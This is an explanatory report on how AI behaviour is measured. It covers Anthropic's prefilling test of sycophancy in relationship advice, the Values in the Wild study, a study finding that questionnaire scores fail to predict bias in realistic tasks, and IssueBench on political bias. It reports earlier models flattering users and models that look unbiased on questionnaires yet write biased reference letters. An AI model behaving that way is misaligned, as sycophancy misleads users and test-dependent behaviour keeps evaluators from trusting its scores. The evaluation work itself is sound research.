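Anthropic used its findings to write artificial relationship conversations for training Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview. It then tested the new models on real guidance chats that users had submitted with feedback and in which earlier models had been sycophantic. Each new model received part of a chat as if it had written the earlier replies itself, a technique called *prefilling*, and a grader judged what it wrote next. Opus 4.7's sycophancy rate on relationships was half that of Opus 4.6. Both new models were also less sycophantic across guidance as a whole.

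The rates from this test don't measure how common the failures are. Anthropic chose chats in which a model had already failed, and all of them came from people who had sent feedback. Prefilling makes the test harder still, because Claude tends to stay consistent with what it appears to have said before. In ordinary use, a new model would write its own first reply and might never reach the point where the test begins.

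For the same reasons, the result doesn't mean that sycophancy in relationship chats fell from 25% to 12.5%. The improvement could be larger or smaller in conversations that start well. Choosing chats in which older models failed also puts those models at a disadvantage, because the test leaves out chats that they handled well but a newer model might handle badly. Replaying a random sample of relationship chats with both models would give a fairer comparison. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't tell how much of the improvement came from the new training data, because many other things changed between the models.

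### Values in questionnaires and in conversations

Studies of models' values have a similar problem. Many researchers give models questionnaires that psychologists designed for people, in which the model rates its agreement with a series of statements. Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025), in *Values in the Wild*, instead studied Claude in ordinary use. They started with 700,000 conversations from 18 to 25 February 2025 and kept the 308,210 in which the replies depended more on judgement than on facts. Claude models then listed the values that each reply stated or implied. For example, if someone complained about their job and Claude suggested asking for a different role, the label might be "personal agency".

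This produced 3,307 different values. The most common were helpfulness (in 23.4% of the conversations), professionalism (22.9%) and transparency (17.4%). Others depended heavily on the subject. For example, "healthy boundaries" came up disproportionately often in relationship advice, and "historical accuracy" in discussions of controversial events. Claude strongly resisted the user's values in only 3.0% of conversations, mostly when people asked for things likely to break Anthropic's rules.

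Human reviewers found that the labels fitted the conversations 98.8% of the time. But a label can fit and still be weak evidence about the model. The grader's instructions were to look for places where Claude helped users achieve what they valued, so almost any competent reply could earn the label "helpfulness". How often each label appears also depends on what people ask.

A questionnaire avoids that problem because every model gets the same questions, but it is useful only if the answers predict what the model does elsewhere. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) tested this on 17 models by pairing three questionnaires with realistic tasks.

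| Trait | Example of a questionnaire statement | Realistic task | Correlation between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexism | Women seek power by controlling men | Write reference letters for men and women | Negative |
| Racism | Black people would do as well as white people if they tried harder | Recommend neighbourhoods to Black and white users | Negative |
| Morality | It can never be right to kill someone | Give advice on everyday dilemmas | Weakly positive or negative |

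Models that seemed less sexist or racist on the questionnaires tended to show more bias in the tasks. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for instance, scored low for sexism but filled women's reference letters with words like "warm" and "generous", which can count against applicants for senior jobs. Jung and colleagues suggest that a blunt statement about women triggers a model's safety training, while a request for a letter doesn't. The fixed answer scale may also matter. When the researchers reversed the order of the options, Qwen 2.5 7B gave the same answer to the sexism questions only 19% of the time.

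Each model took both the questionnaire and the task, so a difference in model version can't explain the mismatch. A difference in definition might, because agreeing with a sexist statement and describing women as warm are different behaviours, even if psychologists link them in people. The study also used only one task for each trait. With so few models, chance is an unlikely explanation only for correlations of about 0.5 or more, so the weaker results don't rule out a modest positive relationship. But given these results, anyone who wants to use a questionnaire score to predict behaviour needs to show that it does.

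Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *IssueBench*, combined real requests with experimental control to study political bias. From public collections of chats, they extracted 212 political issues and 3,916 ways people had asked for help with writing, keeping the original spelling mistakes. They combined every issue with every request, in neutral, positive and negative wordings, to produce 2.49 million prompts. They ran a subset of 636,000 on eight models from late 2024 and used another model to classify the position each reply took.

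With neutral wording, each model took one position in at least half of its replies on more than 70% of the issues. This consistency is not always a sign of bias. GPT-4o-mini had a consistent position on 180 issues, and on 69 of them that position was neutral or balanced. Some of the others were subjects such as domestic violence, where few people would want a chatbot to present both sides. The clearer evidence of political bias comes from 20 issues on which the researchers had data about American voters. On these, all eight models were much closer to Democrats than to Republicans.

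IssueBench gives every issue equal weight, however many people ask about it. It can therefore show which way a model leans on an issue but not how often users receive slanted text.
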